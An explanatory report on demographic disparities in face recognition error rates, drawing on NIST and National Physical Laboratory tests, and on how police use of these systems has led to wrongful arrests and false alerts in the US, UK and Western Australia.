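NIST's *FRTE Demographics* attributes differences in miss rates between groups largely to photography. Weak light can leave dark skin underexposed, and strong light can overexpose fair skin. A camera that isn't adjusted for very tall or short people photographs their faces at a tilt. These problems make two pictures of the same person look less alike. False match rates, however, differ between groups even when every picture is excellent.

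A group can also have more false matches but fewer misses than other groups. This happens if the software gives that group higher similarity scores both for pictures of different people and for two pictures of the same person.

The harm from an error depends on how the system is used. Somebody whose phone fails to recognise them can try again, while a false match on a police watchlist can lead police to stop an innocent person. A missed match on the same watchlist helps the wanted person and hinders the police.

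### Guessing a person's sex is a different task

*Gender Shades*, a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, drew wide attention to unequal errors in face software. They tested three companies' products on photographs of members of parliament from African and European countries. The products misclassified the sex of up to 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men.

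People often cite such results as evidence about face recognition, but the study did not test it, as Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) pointed out in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*. A program that guesses sex chooses between two labels for one photograph, while a recogniser compares the embeddings of two photographs. A recogniser might therefore match a woman to her passport even if another program had labelled her a man. The study gave good reason to test recognisers for similar problems, but its error rates do not apply to face recognition.

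### What NIST has measured since 2019

Grother and colleagues ran that test on 189 algorithms from 99 developers, using 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs came from US police files, visa and immigration applications, and border crossings. Only the police files recorded race, so for the other photographs the researchers used country of birth as a rough substitute and chose 24 countries with little long-distance immigration.

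On the good application photographs, false matches were most common among people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common among Eastern Europeans. False match rates could differ by a factor of 100 between two countries. Several algorithms developed in China, however, had low rates for East Asian faces. In the US police files, American Indians had the highest rates. Women had higher rates than men across algorithms and photo collections, but the differences between ethnic groups were larger.

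Groups ranked differently on misses than on false matches. In police photographs, White and African American people had the lowest miss rates, although African Americans had more false matches than White people. In the lower-quality border photographs, people born in Africa and the Caribbean generally had more misses, especially if they were older.

Error rates can still differ widely between groups in more recent software. Grother gave the example of an algorithm that Innovatrics submitted in March 2023. At the same threshold, it wrongly matched about one pair in 72 among Nigerian women over 65 and one in 16,000 among Polish men aged 20 to 35, a 220-fold difference.

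NIST's newest tables for searches, which it explained in December 2025, cover eight groups defined by sex and four regions of birth. The gallery holds border photographs of about 350,000 adults. NIST sets each algorithm's threshold so that 0.2 per cent of searches for Eastern European women who are not in the gallery wrongly return a match. In its examples, this error rate was about 200 times as high for East Asian women, or roughly 40 per cent of searches, and 19 times as high for West African women. In another example, no group's rate was more than three times that of Eastern European women.

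Part of the difference comes from the unequal group sizes in the gallery, which contains about 94,000 East Asian women, 28,000 Eastern European women and 11,000 West African women. A larger group offers more chances of a false match. NIST estimates the underlying false match rate by dividing each group's rate by the number of people in that group. This reduces the factor for East Asian women from 200 to about 60 but raises the factor for West African women from 19 to about 50. The software was therefore almost as bad at telling West African women apart as East Asian women, but this was less visible in the original rates because the gallery contained fewer West African women.

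### The British test of Cognitec's software

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested version 5.5 of Cognitec's police search software on still photographs of the 401 volunteers from the street-camera study. The gallery to be searched held about 180,000 police photographs, divided equally between men and women and between Asian, Black and White people. The laboratory ran 3,513 searches for people who were in the gallery and 3,914 for people who were not.

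| Group | FPIR at 0.70 | FPIR at 0.80 | FPIR at 0.85 | TPIR at 0.80 | TPIR at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 11.6% | 0.04% | 0.0% | 98.7% | 91.3% |
| Asian | 43.7% | 4.0% | 0.2% | 99.4% | 97.9% |
| Black | 51.0% | 5.5% | 0.6% | 99.2% | 86.9% |
| White women | 14.9% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 98.6% | 92.1% |
| White men | 8.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 98.8% | 90.5% |
| Asian women | 48.0% | 3.0% | 0.0% | 99.2% | 96.9% |
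| Asian men | 38.6% | 5.3% | 0.4% | 99.6% | 99.0% |
| Black women | 71.6% | 9.9% | 1.2% | 99.4% | 90.1% |
| Black men | 26.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 98.9% | 83.0% |

At a threshold of 0.80, nearly one in ten searches for a Black woman who was not in the gallery matched her to someone else. The photographs were sharp, with about 200 pixels between the eyes, so poor image quality is an unlikely explanation.

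The ratio between groups grew with the threshold, as expected from the bell curves. The rate for Black people was about four times the rate for White people at a threshold of 0.70, ten times at 0.75 and 140 times at 0.80. The last ratio is very imprecise because the standard error of the White rate was as large as the rate itself, as it would be if a single volunteer had caused all the false positives. But the overall difference is very unlikely to be due to chance (probability below one in 1,000).

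The rate of false matches also varied with age. At 0.80, the software returned a false match in 5.2 per cent of searches for people aged 21 to 29, compared with 0.1 per cent for those aged 42 to 76.

At a threshold of 0.90 there were no false positives for any group, but the software missed more people, and its miss rate varied between groups. It failed to return 17 per cent of Black men and 1 per cent of Asian men. Asian people had many false matches at lower thresholds and few misses, which would happen if the software gave them higher scores in both correct and incorrect comparisons. Black men had the opposite pattern, and Black women had the most false matches but a nearly average miss rate.

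When police search for an unknown suspect, a false match mainly harms the person in the gallery whose name comes up. In searches for people not in the gallery, with no threshold set, the top candidate was a Black woman 20 per cent of the time and a White man 13 per cent. A threshold of 0.70 lowered both shares, but far more for White men, who came up in about 1 per cent of searches, than for Black women, who came up in about 13 per cent.

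Those figures assume that police search for all six groups equally often. The National Physical Laboratory also weighted the searches to match arrests in England and Wales. Black women made up about 1 per cent of those arrests but 9 per cent of the top candidates at 0.70, while White men made up 69 per cent of arrests and 29 per cent of the candidates. Black women's share of the candidates would probably be lower in a real police gallery, which would contain far fewer of them than this balanced one.

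### A more accurate algorithm on the same photographs

The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) repeated the test with software that the Home Office plans to use for its new face-matching service. Every search for a person in the gallery ranked the right photograph first. Excluding one pair of identical twins, the lowest score for a correct match was 3,981 and the highest for a stranger was 3,051. Any threshold between these scores gave a TPIR of 100 per cent and an FPIR of zero for every group.

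Outside that range, the error rates of Idemia's software differed between groups, but by less than Cognitec's. At a threshold that gave an overall FPIR of 2 per cent, Idemia's rate was 2.4 per cent for Black people and 1.5 per cent for White people. Cognitec's overall rate at a threshold of 0.80 was similar, at 2.7 per cent, but its rate was 5.5 per cent for Black people and 0.04 per cent for White people. Idemia's software was therefore more accurate at telling strangers apart, and its accuracy varied less between the two groups.

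At a very strict threshold, Idemia's software missed more Black women than Black men, while Cognitec's missed more Black men. A police force that changes supplier cannot assume the new software will miss the same group most often.

The perfect result is also limited because the volunteers included only 60 Black women. If one Black woman in 20 were prone to false matches, a random group of 60 would still include none of these women about 5 per cent of the time. The test did not include blurred or distant pictures either.

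### What "not statistically significant" can hide

Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* describes two studies that the force commissioned of the software behind its street cameras, one by the University of Cambridge and the other the National Physical Laboratory's Corsight test. Both found that the software recognised Black men on the watchlist more often than any other group, but the difference was statistically significant only in the Cambridge study. The force paused its use of the cameras after receiving the Cambridge results.

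The two findings are compatible because a small or noisy test can easily miss a real difference. A difference is statistically significant only if one that large would rarely arise by chance. Both studies found a difference in the same direction, which makes the disparity more credible. The disparity can matter even when every alert is correct, because a wanted Black man would be more likely to be stopped than an equally wanted White man.

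The evidence on false alerts is weaker. Essex Police says neither study found that the software falsely identified any group disproportionately, but only three volunteers in the laboratory's test set off false alerts at the threshold of 55. Black people made up 111 of the 401 volunteers, so if everyone were equally at risk, all three would be Black about 2 per cent of the time, and at least two would be Black about 19 per cent of the time. A simple count of people could therefore show a higher risk for Black volunteers, by the usual 5 per cent standard, only if all three were Black.

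If each Black volunteer were ten times as likely as anyone else to set off false alerts, all three people who did so would be Black only about half the time. This comparison would therefore miss even a tenfold difference in about half of such tests, and a threefold difference in 85 per cent of them. The result is good evidence that false alerts were rare, but almost no evidence that they were equally rare in every group.

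The National Physical Laboratory counts a system as equitable if the differences between groups are not statistically significant. This makes a small test easier to pass than a large one. A better standard would also account for how large a difference the test could have missed.

At a threshold of 0.85, the laboratory judged the differences in Cognitec's false positives too small to be significant, although the rate was 1.2 per cent for Black women and zero for White people. The clear differences at the lower thresholds of 0.75 and 0.80 suggest that the difference at 0.85 was real too.

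The laboratory also compared many pairs of groups without tightening its 5 per cent standard, so a few significant results could be due to chance. The difference in Cognitec's false positives between White people and the other two groups is too strong for this to matter. The difference between women and men is less certain, since chance alone would produce one at least as large 2.5 per cent of the time.

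### When a score becomes evidence in court

Forensic laboratories increasingly convert a similarity score into a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the score is if two pictures show the same person than if they show different people. A laboratory works out this conversion, called a calibration, from many pairs of pictures whose identities it knows. If it uses one calibration for everybody, the likelihood ratios will be too high for any group in which pictures of different people get unusually high similarity scores.

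*Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison* (Geradts, 2026) measured this effect with eight recognisers, including one commercial system used in forensic work. Because real security camera pictures with known identities are scarce, Geradts generated 4,991 artificial people from 18 ancestry groups and rendered each as passport photographs, security camera stills and video.

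Geradts found that false matches on the artificial stills and video were two to three times as common as average among South Asian, Southeast Asian and Afro-Caribbean faces, and almost absent among European ones. A single calibration for all groups overstated the evidence most for Indonesian faces and understated it most for Northern European ones, which an overall accuracy figure would not reveal. If the calibration was right for the average group, evidence that should have a likelihood ratio of 1,000 would be given a ratio of about 2,100 for an Indonesian suspect and 390 for a Northern European one.

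The artificial faces may exaggerate the effect. One image generator made West African faces so alike that Geradts had to discard 70 per cent of them as near-duplicates, compared with 26 per cent of Northern European faces. A second generator produced differences about half as large. But the differences went in the same general direction with real photographs. In one collection of 800 people, the gap between groups was as large as with artificial faces, and in a collection of better pictures it was about a third of that size.

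Geradts found almost no difference between groups on the artificial passport photographs. NIST found large differences on real portraits, at much stricter thresholds, and its results are a better guide to how face recognition works on real passports.

### Training data, photography and the gallery

Unbalanced training data is a plausible cause of many differences in false match rates between groups. A network trained on few people from a group may not learn the features that distinguish them, so it may place their embeddings too close together. Some Chinese algorithms have low false match rates on East Asian faces, which supports this explanation because their developers probably trained them on many such faces. But none of these tests varied only the training data, so they don't measure how much of the difference it causes. It is also unclear whether training data explains the higher false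 match rates among women, which NIST found in software from many developers.

Differences in photo quality explain misses better than they explain false matches. Geradts estimated that ancestry shifted the similarity scores for pairs of different people by 0.42 standard deviations, close to the 0.5 in the bell-curve example. Adjusting for image quality, sex, age and features such as glasses reduced the estimate only to 0.35.

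The make-up of the gallery affects how often these differences lead to false alarms, as in the earlier watchlist example. For searches for people from group i, NIST (2022) writes the false positive rate as

FPIRᵢ ≈ Σⱼ FMRᵢⱼ × nⱼ

where nⱼ is the number of people from group j in the gallery and FMRᵢⱼ is the false match rate between the two groups. NIST illustrates it with a gallery of 20,000 women and 80,000 men. The invented false match rate is one in 100,000 between women, one in 10 million between men and zero between a woman and a man. Searches for women who are not in the gallery then return a false match about 20 per cent of the time, and searches for men 0.8 per cent of the time. With 1,000 searches for each sex, women account for about 200 of the 208 false alarms, although they make up only a fifth of the gallery.

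If the gallery held 1,000 women and 99,000 men instead, both rates would be about 1 per cent. The software would still be 100 times worse at telling women apart, but it would appear fair in a test on that gallery. If an operator later added more women, the rates would differ again.

### What the remedies achieve and cost

Three of the remedies in the table come from the tests of Cognitec, Idemia and the artificial faces. The bell-curve example supplies the fourth.

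| Remedy | Improvement | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Replace Cognitec's algorithm with Idemia's | No errors for any group at a suitable threshold | Tested only on good photographs |
| Raise Cognitec's threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 | FPIR for Black women falls from 9.9% to zero | TPIR for Black men falls from 98.9% to 83.0% |
| Set a separate threshold for each group | Equal false match rates in principle | The system must know each person's group |
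| Normalise scores on artificial video | Ratio of highest to lowest group FMR falls from 33 to 12 | Less reliable likelihood ratios on real surveillance pictures |

Replacing the algorithm is the most attractive option because it can reduce false matches and misses at once. But a more accurate algorithm may not narrow the differences between groups. The recogniser that gave Geradts the most accurate likelihood ratios on artificial security camera stills had the largest gap between groups on video. An agency therefore needs to test each new version separately for each group, using the kind of pictures the agency works with.

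An agency that keeps its algorithm can set the threshold based on the group with the highest false match rate, as NIST recommends. In the bell-curve example, raising the threshold by half a standard deviation lowers group B's rate to about one in a million and group A's to one in 13 million. The rates are still unequal, but neither exceeds the limit. The higher threshold also causes more misses for everyone. This increase is small where scores for genuine matches are far above the threshold and large where they are not.

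Separate thresholds would avoid setting a stricter threshold for people who do not need it. But somebody would have to record each person's ethnicity, or software would have to infer it. A classifier Geradts tried assigned faces to the right group only 54 per cent of the time. Calibrating the likelihood ratios separately for each group did not improve their overall accuracy, and it would require a court to accept a suspect's ethnicity as part of the calculation.

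Score normalisation needs no such labels. The software compares each probe with a fixed set of strangers, then calculates

adjusted score = (score − m) / d

where m and d are the average and standard deviation of the probe's scores against those strangers. Suppose that two probes each score 0.50 against a photograph in the gallery, and that d is 0.05 for both. If the first averages 0.30 against the strangers and the second 0.20, their adjusted scores are 4 and 6. The first face resembles many people, so its score of 0.50 counts for less.

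The version in the table uses only the 100 highest scores from a set of 600 strangers. On artificial video it also cut misses from 53 to 30 per cent. But on real surveillance pictures it gave 4 to 7 per cent of pairs of strangers a likelihood ratio above 1, which wrongly favours the conclusion that they are the same person. A simpler version that used all 600 scores did this for only 0.5 per cent of pairs. It also roughly halved the ratio between the highest and lowest false match rates in one collection of real faces, but did not remove the difference.

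None of these adjustments can restore detail that a camera did not record. Better lighting and an adjustable camera can prevent misses caused by bad exposure or a tilted view.

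## What happens when face recognition is put to use

Better cameras would also help police, because many of their searches start with a poor picture. But in several of the best-documented wrongful arrests, officers had, or could easily have found, evidence that cleared the person. Street cameras that compare crowds with a watchlist have produced few known false alerts in London and Western Australia. Records of wrongful arrests and false alerts don't show how many wanted people the software missed.

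### From a still image to an arrest

Robert Dillon's lawsuit against police in Florida describes one search almost step by step, though the *First Amended Complaint* (2026) gives only Dillon's side. In November 2023 a man tried to persuade a girl under 12 to leave a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach with him. The next morning, an officer used a phone to photograph the restaurant's security video on a computer screen. The face in the photographs was small, partly in shadow, turned to one side and less clear than in the original video.

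A sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran the photographs through a face recognition program and reported that Dillon, who lived more than 300 miles away, was "a 93% match on facial features". The sergeant did not say how many other people the program had suggested or how they had scored. The detective repeated the figure in the warrant application without saying that a similarity score is not a probability. One gallery available to the sheriff's office held more than 38.5 million images in 2022, so it probably contained somebody who looked like the culprit, even if the culprit was not in it.

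Police then showed six photographs to the restaurant's manager, who picked Dillon and wrote that she was completely sure. She had been busy that night and had not heard everything the man said to the girl. She had also called the man a regular customer, although Dillon lives 300 miles away. Number-plate cameras had not recorded either of Dillon's vehicles in the county. Dillon had denied everything by telephone and described a scar running from hairline to nose. According to the complaint, the detective omitted all these points from the warrant application. A judge signed the warrant in August 2024, police arrested Dillon at home, and prosecutors later dropped the case.

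The manager's choice added little evidence, although it looked like a second, independent identification. The software had selected Dillon because he resembled the man in the video. Police then chose the other five people because they resembled Dillon, so Dillon was probably the closest match to the man the manager remembered.

Some invented figures show how much this matters. Suppose that a witness picks the real culprit from a line-up 70 per cent of the time, an innocent person with no special resemblance 10 per cent of the time, and an innocent lookalike 60 per cent of the time. If an ordinary suspect has a 20 per cent chance of being guilty before the line-up, a pick raises that chance to about 64 per cent. If software found the suspect, who must be either the culprit or an innocent lookalike, a pick raises the same 20 per cent chance to only about 23 per cent.

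### How reviewers choose from a list

Before an investigator acts on a match, someone usually has to pick it from the software's list. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, tested people on lists from a system that screens passport applications for fraud. Participants made errors in more than half of the searches for adults and more than 60 per cent of those for children. Trained passport officers who used the system every day did no better than students.

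People make fewer errors in ordinary tests with pairs of strangers than when they choose from the software's lists. The lists are probably harder because they contain the most similar faces in a large database. A more accurate algorithm puts the right person on the list more often, but it may also find closer lookalikes. If the right person is on the list in 99 per cent of searches and the reviewer chooses correctly half the time, only about half of searches identify the right person. The choice of reviewer matters, since forensic examiners did much better than students in Phillips and colleagues' test.

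A suggestion from the software also influences the reviewer. In *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024) asked people to compare pairs of faces after seeing the answer of a system that was always right. Only 10 per cent of the pairs showed different people. No participant matched the system's accuracy, so each must have overruled some correct answers. People who saw the system's decision without its similarity score were more inclined to answer "match" and were overconfident on difficult pairs. They were as accurate as people who saw the score, so showing the score may reduce the bias towards "match" without improving accuracy.

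Wrong suggestions can make people less accurate at matching faces than they would be without help. Fysh and Bindemann (2018), in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, labelled pairs of faces as the same person, different people or unresolved. On the unresolved pairs, people accepted 74 to 88 per cent of genuine matches but rejected only 40 to 69 per cent of mismatches. They generally did worse when the label was wrong.

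This matters at automatic passport gates, where an officer handles the travellers the software cannot match. In NIST's October 2026 results for visa and border photographs, the best algorithm would refer about 140 of every 100,000 genuine travellers to an officer, and the median developer's algorithm would refer about 780. NIST made these measurements independently on real border pictures, but they cover only the software. If officers did as badly as Fysh and Bindemann's participants, they would accept between 31 and 60 per cent of the impostors the gate had stopped.

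### Wrongful arrests in the United States

According to Dillon's complaint, there are 15 known cases in which American police relied on a wrong face recognition result and arrested an innocent person. In more than half of them, a witness picked that person from a set of photographs after the face recognition result. The table covers five cases. Most of the details come from the complaint, and the rest come from Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest in US linked to facial recognition error* and TheGrio (2026).

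| Person and date of arrest | Fault in the search | Fault in the investigation | Time in custody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nijeer Parks, 2019 | Wrong match | An officer agreed by eye, despite an alibi police could have checked | Ten days |
| Robert Williams, 2020 | Wrong match from a poor surveillance image | Police relied on a line-up built around the match | About 30 hours |
| Randal Reid, 2022 | Wrong match | Reid had never been to Louisiana, where police had obtained the warrant | Nearly a week |
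| Robert Dillon, 2024 | Wrong match, reportedly from a photograph of a screen | Police relied on a similar line-up and left out contrary evidence | One night |
| Jalil Richardson, reported in 2026 | Wrong match, reported as 85 per cent accurate | Richardson was at work in another state | Nearly three months |

The investigation failed in all five cases. Poor images contributed to at least the Williams case and, if the complaint is right, the Dillon case. The published accounts do not show whether the algorithm also failed. It made a mistake if the culprit was in the gallery and ranked below an innocent person, although a blurred picture could have caused that. If the culprit was not in the gallery, a search without a threshold would be expected to return a list of innocent lookalikes.

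Richardson's arrest shows how little checking it can take to clear someone. Police linked Richardson, who lived in North Carolina, to the sale of a stolen car in Jacksonville. Common Dreams reports that prosecutors dropped the charges after he produced timesheets from his job. The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office said in response that face recognition is "just one tool in a large toolbox for investigators". That defence is fair only if the other tools can correct a wrong match, and in this case Richardson had to supply the evidence himself.

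The same office has other disputed cases. Local prosecutors told Action News Jax of two, those of Richardson and Dillon, in which its face searches had helped lead police to the wrong suspect. *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026) reports a third, in which a 38-year-old man lost $45,000 and a court separated him from his daughter. McConvey (October 2026), in *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*, blames police for treating the software's possible matches as grounds for arrest instead of leads to investigate.

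Under Jacksonville Beach police policy, results from the department's usual search system were already "strictly investigative leads", but the policy didn't specify what an officer had to check before seeking a warrant. Detroit and Indiana now forbid police to arrest someone based only on a face search and a line-up. This rule directly addresses the weakness in Dillon's case, because it stops officers from treating the same resemblance as two separate pieces of evidence.

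The 15 cases are not enough to calculate an error rate, because nobody has published a matching count of American searches or of the arrests that followed them. Wrongful arrests can also take years to become public, so the true number is probably higher than 15, though these figures don't show by how much. Maryland police had an Oklahoma woman, Kimberlee Williams, arrested in June 2021, but the case became public only in April 2026.

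### Street cameras in London and Western Australia

When a street camera raises an alert, an officer can check it by speaking to the person on the spot. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists all 295 times London's main police force used these cameras between 6 January and 16 October. These deployments involved about 4.65 million faces, 2,880 alerts and 1,500 arrests. Most used a watchlist of 17,000 to 19,000 people.

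Western Australia's police ran a five-month face recognition trial at 43 locations in 2026. RTRFM's *WA Facial Recognition Trial Raises Ethical Questions* (2026) gives interim figures of more than 900,000 faces scanned and 79 arrests. Bot Mutiny's *WA Police Facial Recognition Trial Scanned 1.38 Million Faces* (2026) gives final figures of 1,380,882 faces and 122 arrests, and EconoTimes' *Western Australia Facial Recognition Trial Reports 122 Arrests, Alert Links Unspecified* (2026) gives a total of 292 alerts. The table also includes a British Transport Police trial at London railway stations, taken from *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) by Big Brother Watch, which campaigns against the technology.

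| Police force | Faces | Alerts | Confirmed false alerts | False alerts per face | Share of alerts that were false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metropolitan Police | 4.65 million | 2,880 | 17 | 1 in 270,000 | 0.6% |
| Western Australia | 1.38 million | 292 | 9 | 1 in 150,000 | 3.1% |
| British Transport Police | 330,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 in 330,000 | 100% |

Police in Western Australia quote an error rate of 0.00065 per cent, the share of all scanned faces that caused a false alert. Civil Liberties Australia disputes how they calculated it. Radar Digital's *Facial recognition in Australia* (2026) gives both this figure and the share of alerts that were false, 3.08 per cent. Both are correct, but the first matters more to a passer-by and the second to an officer who has just received an alert. Police spoke to all nine people who set off false alerts but arrested none of them.

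The railway trial shows how far apart the two rates can be. Its false alert rate per face was about the same as the Metropolitan Police's, yet its only alert was wrong. If it had produced correct alerts at the Metropolitan Police's rate, its 330,000 faces would have led to about 200. The published totals do not show whether it produced none because the watchlist was much shorter, because few people on it used those stations, or because the cameras missed them.

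The London figures also depend on what the force counts as false. It lists about 50 of the 2,880 alerts as true but unconfirmed. If all of these were false, the share of false alerts would rise from 0.6 to 2.3 per cent, which is still low.

False alerts can still harm people who are not arrested. The Metropolitan Police's cameras wrongly identified Shaun Thompson, a campaigner against knife crime, who says that officers held him for 30 minutes until he proved his identity. The force has since announced that it won a court challenge to its use of the cameras. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (June 2026) reported plans to attach cameras to lampposts and other structures in the West End and Soho by the end of the year.

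The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reports that eight of ten earlier false alerts, listed in the force's annual report on its cameras, involved Black people. The force called the sample very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. The likelihood of such an imbalance arising by chance depends on the ethnic mix of the people who walked past. If everyone were equally at risk of a false alert, at least eight of ten would involve Black people about 1 per cent of the time in a crowd that was 40 per cent Black, and about 5 per cent of the time in a crowd that was half Black. The force's table of deployments does not give the ethnicity of passers-by, so outsiders cannot check whether chance is a plausible explanation.

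### Why missed people rarely appear in the figures

If a wanted man walks past a camera and nothing happens, nobody knows that there was anything to record. The Metropolitan Police's table has columns for true and false alerts but none for misses. Its roughly 2,860 true alerts are compatible with very different levels of performance:

| Share of listed people recognised | Listed people who walked past | People missed |
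|---|---|---|
| 89% | 3,210 | 350 |
| 50% | 5,720 | 2,860 |
| 25% | 11,440 | 8,580 |

The force would publish the same number of alerts in all three cases, so its false alert rate is not directly comparable with a laboratory result, which reports false alerts and misses at the same threshold. In Mansfield's street test, NEC's software recognised 89 per cent of volunteers at a threshold of 0.60. The Metropolitan Police now uses 0.64. If the scores still mean the same thing, this higher threshold should produce fewer false alerts than the test did but miss more people.

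Police could use volunteers, as Mansfield did, to measure how often the system misses people on the watchlist. A small test on ordinary working days would also include rain, winter light and old watchlist photographs, which Mansfield's summer test did not.

Searches of still images have a similar problem. If a search finds nobody, the suspect may not be in the gallery, or the software may have missed them. Police might only find out which if they later identify the suspect another way and check the gallery.

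### How UK police reversed a stricter threshold

UK police can search about 19 million custody photographs on the Police National Database using face recognition, and do so about 25,000 times a month. In September 2024, police chiefs learned from a National Physical Laboratory review that the software was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher threshold for suggesting a match. Wilding and Boffey found from the council's documents that it reversed the order a month later (*UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*).

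The higher threshold greatly reduced the bias, but the share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56 to 14 per cent. Police forces complained that "a once effective tactic, returned results of limited benefit". At 25,000 searches a month, the change would have cut the number that returned a possible match from about 14,000 to 3,500.

Losing these results would be serious if most were correct, but the reported figures do not show how many were. In the National Physical Laboratory's test on good photographs, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 reduced the rate of correct matches by 1.5 to 12 percentage points, depending on the ethnic group. Police lost three-quarters of the searches that had returned results. Many of the lost results may therefore have been false leads. Another possible explanation is that real police images score much lower than the test photographs, in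 which case the test overstates how often a search finds the right person. Both explanations could be true, and police could find out by checking a sample of the lost results against cases they later solved.

The public did not learn of the bias until December 2025. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the laboratory's findings said that the problem arose "in a limited set of circumstances" and that the software returned the right person in over 99 per cent of searches if that person was in the gallery. The Home Office relied on human checks to prevent harm. A trained operator looks at every possible match, an investigating officer then reviews it, and police must find other evidence before acting. The Home Office had also bought a new algorithm, which it planned to test in early 2026, and asked the police inspectorate to examine the matter.

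The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, had not known either. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the deputy commissioner called it "disappointing" that nobody had told the ICO earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police. The ICO asked for "urgent clarity".

As of November 2025, police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches. This is only partly reassuring, because a force can report a wrongful arrest only if it recognises it and traces it to the search. Nobody knows how many people police have questioned after a false match. The human checks are a safeguard, but White and colleagues' 2015 results suggest they will let some false matches through, and a lower threshold gives reviewers more lookalikes to rule out.

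### Whether laboratory scores justify police use

Canmetin, Zaccour and Rocher (2025) argue in *Why We Shouldn’t Trust Facial Recognition’s Glowing Test Scores* that the tests use pictures that are too clean, galleries that are too small and subjects who are too unlike the people police scan. They also cite early London trials in which an independent review could confirm only eight of 42 matches. Ritchie and Gray reply in *Facial recognition technology used by police is now very accurate* that leading algorithms miss fewer than 1 per cent of people in NIST's tests, with false positives held at 0.3 per cent, and that people do far worse. People misjudged up to 32.5 per cent of face pairs in one standard test and up to 34 per cent in another.

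The criticism of the test pictures is strongest for searches with still images. NIST does test with real mugshots, border photographs, kiosk pictures and surveillance video, but the scores that companies and police quote usually come from the better pictures. A photograph of a screen showing a shadowed, turned face is far worse than those. For street cameras, the critics' early example, in which 8 of 42 matches (19 per cent) were confirmed, is out of date. The Metropolitan Police now confirms about 98 per cent of its alerts, though the force does the confirming itself.

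Gallery size is a weaker reason to doubt that test results apply to police searches. NIST tests galleries of 12 million people, the UK database has 19 million pictures, and Florida's had 38.5 million in 2022. At a fixed threshold, a search of the Florida gallery would produce only about three times as many false matches as a search of NIST's. The published tests are a poor guide to searches by companies whose galleries hold hundreds of millions of faces from the web.

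The critics are also right about who takes part in the tests. The National Physical Laboratory's street test had few volunteers under 18 and none under 12, so we cannot tell from it how often the cameras misidentify children. Ritchie and Gray suggest that lower accuracy on non-white faces is no longer a problem with the systems used in the UK. They also cite a 99 per cent success rate for UK database searches, apparently from the laboratory's test of Cognitec's software. But in that test, the software produced far more false matches for Black people than for White people at some settings.

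The comparison with unaided people is sound for a narrow task, such as checking whether a traveller matches a passport. In a police search, however, the software picks out the faces most like the suspect's from among millions, and a person then has to reject the lookalikes, which people do badly. Human error therefore supports using software to compare two photographs, but it also makes it risky to rely on a reviewer to catch the software's mistakes. Neither side's figures compare how often investigations lead to wrongful arrests with and without the software, which one would also need to know to judge whether police should use these searches at all.
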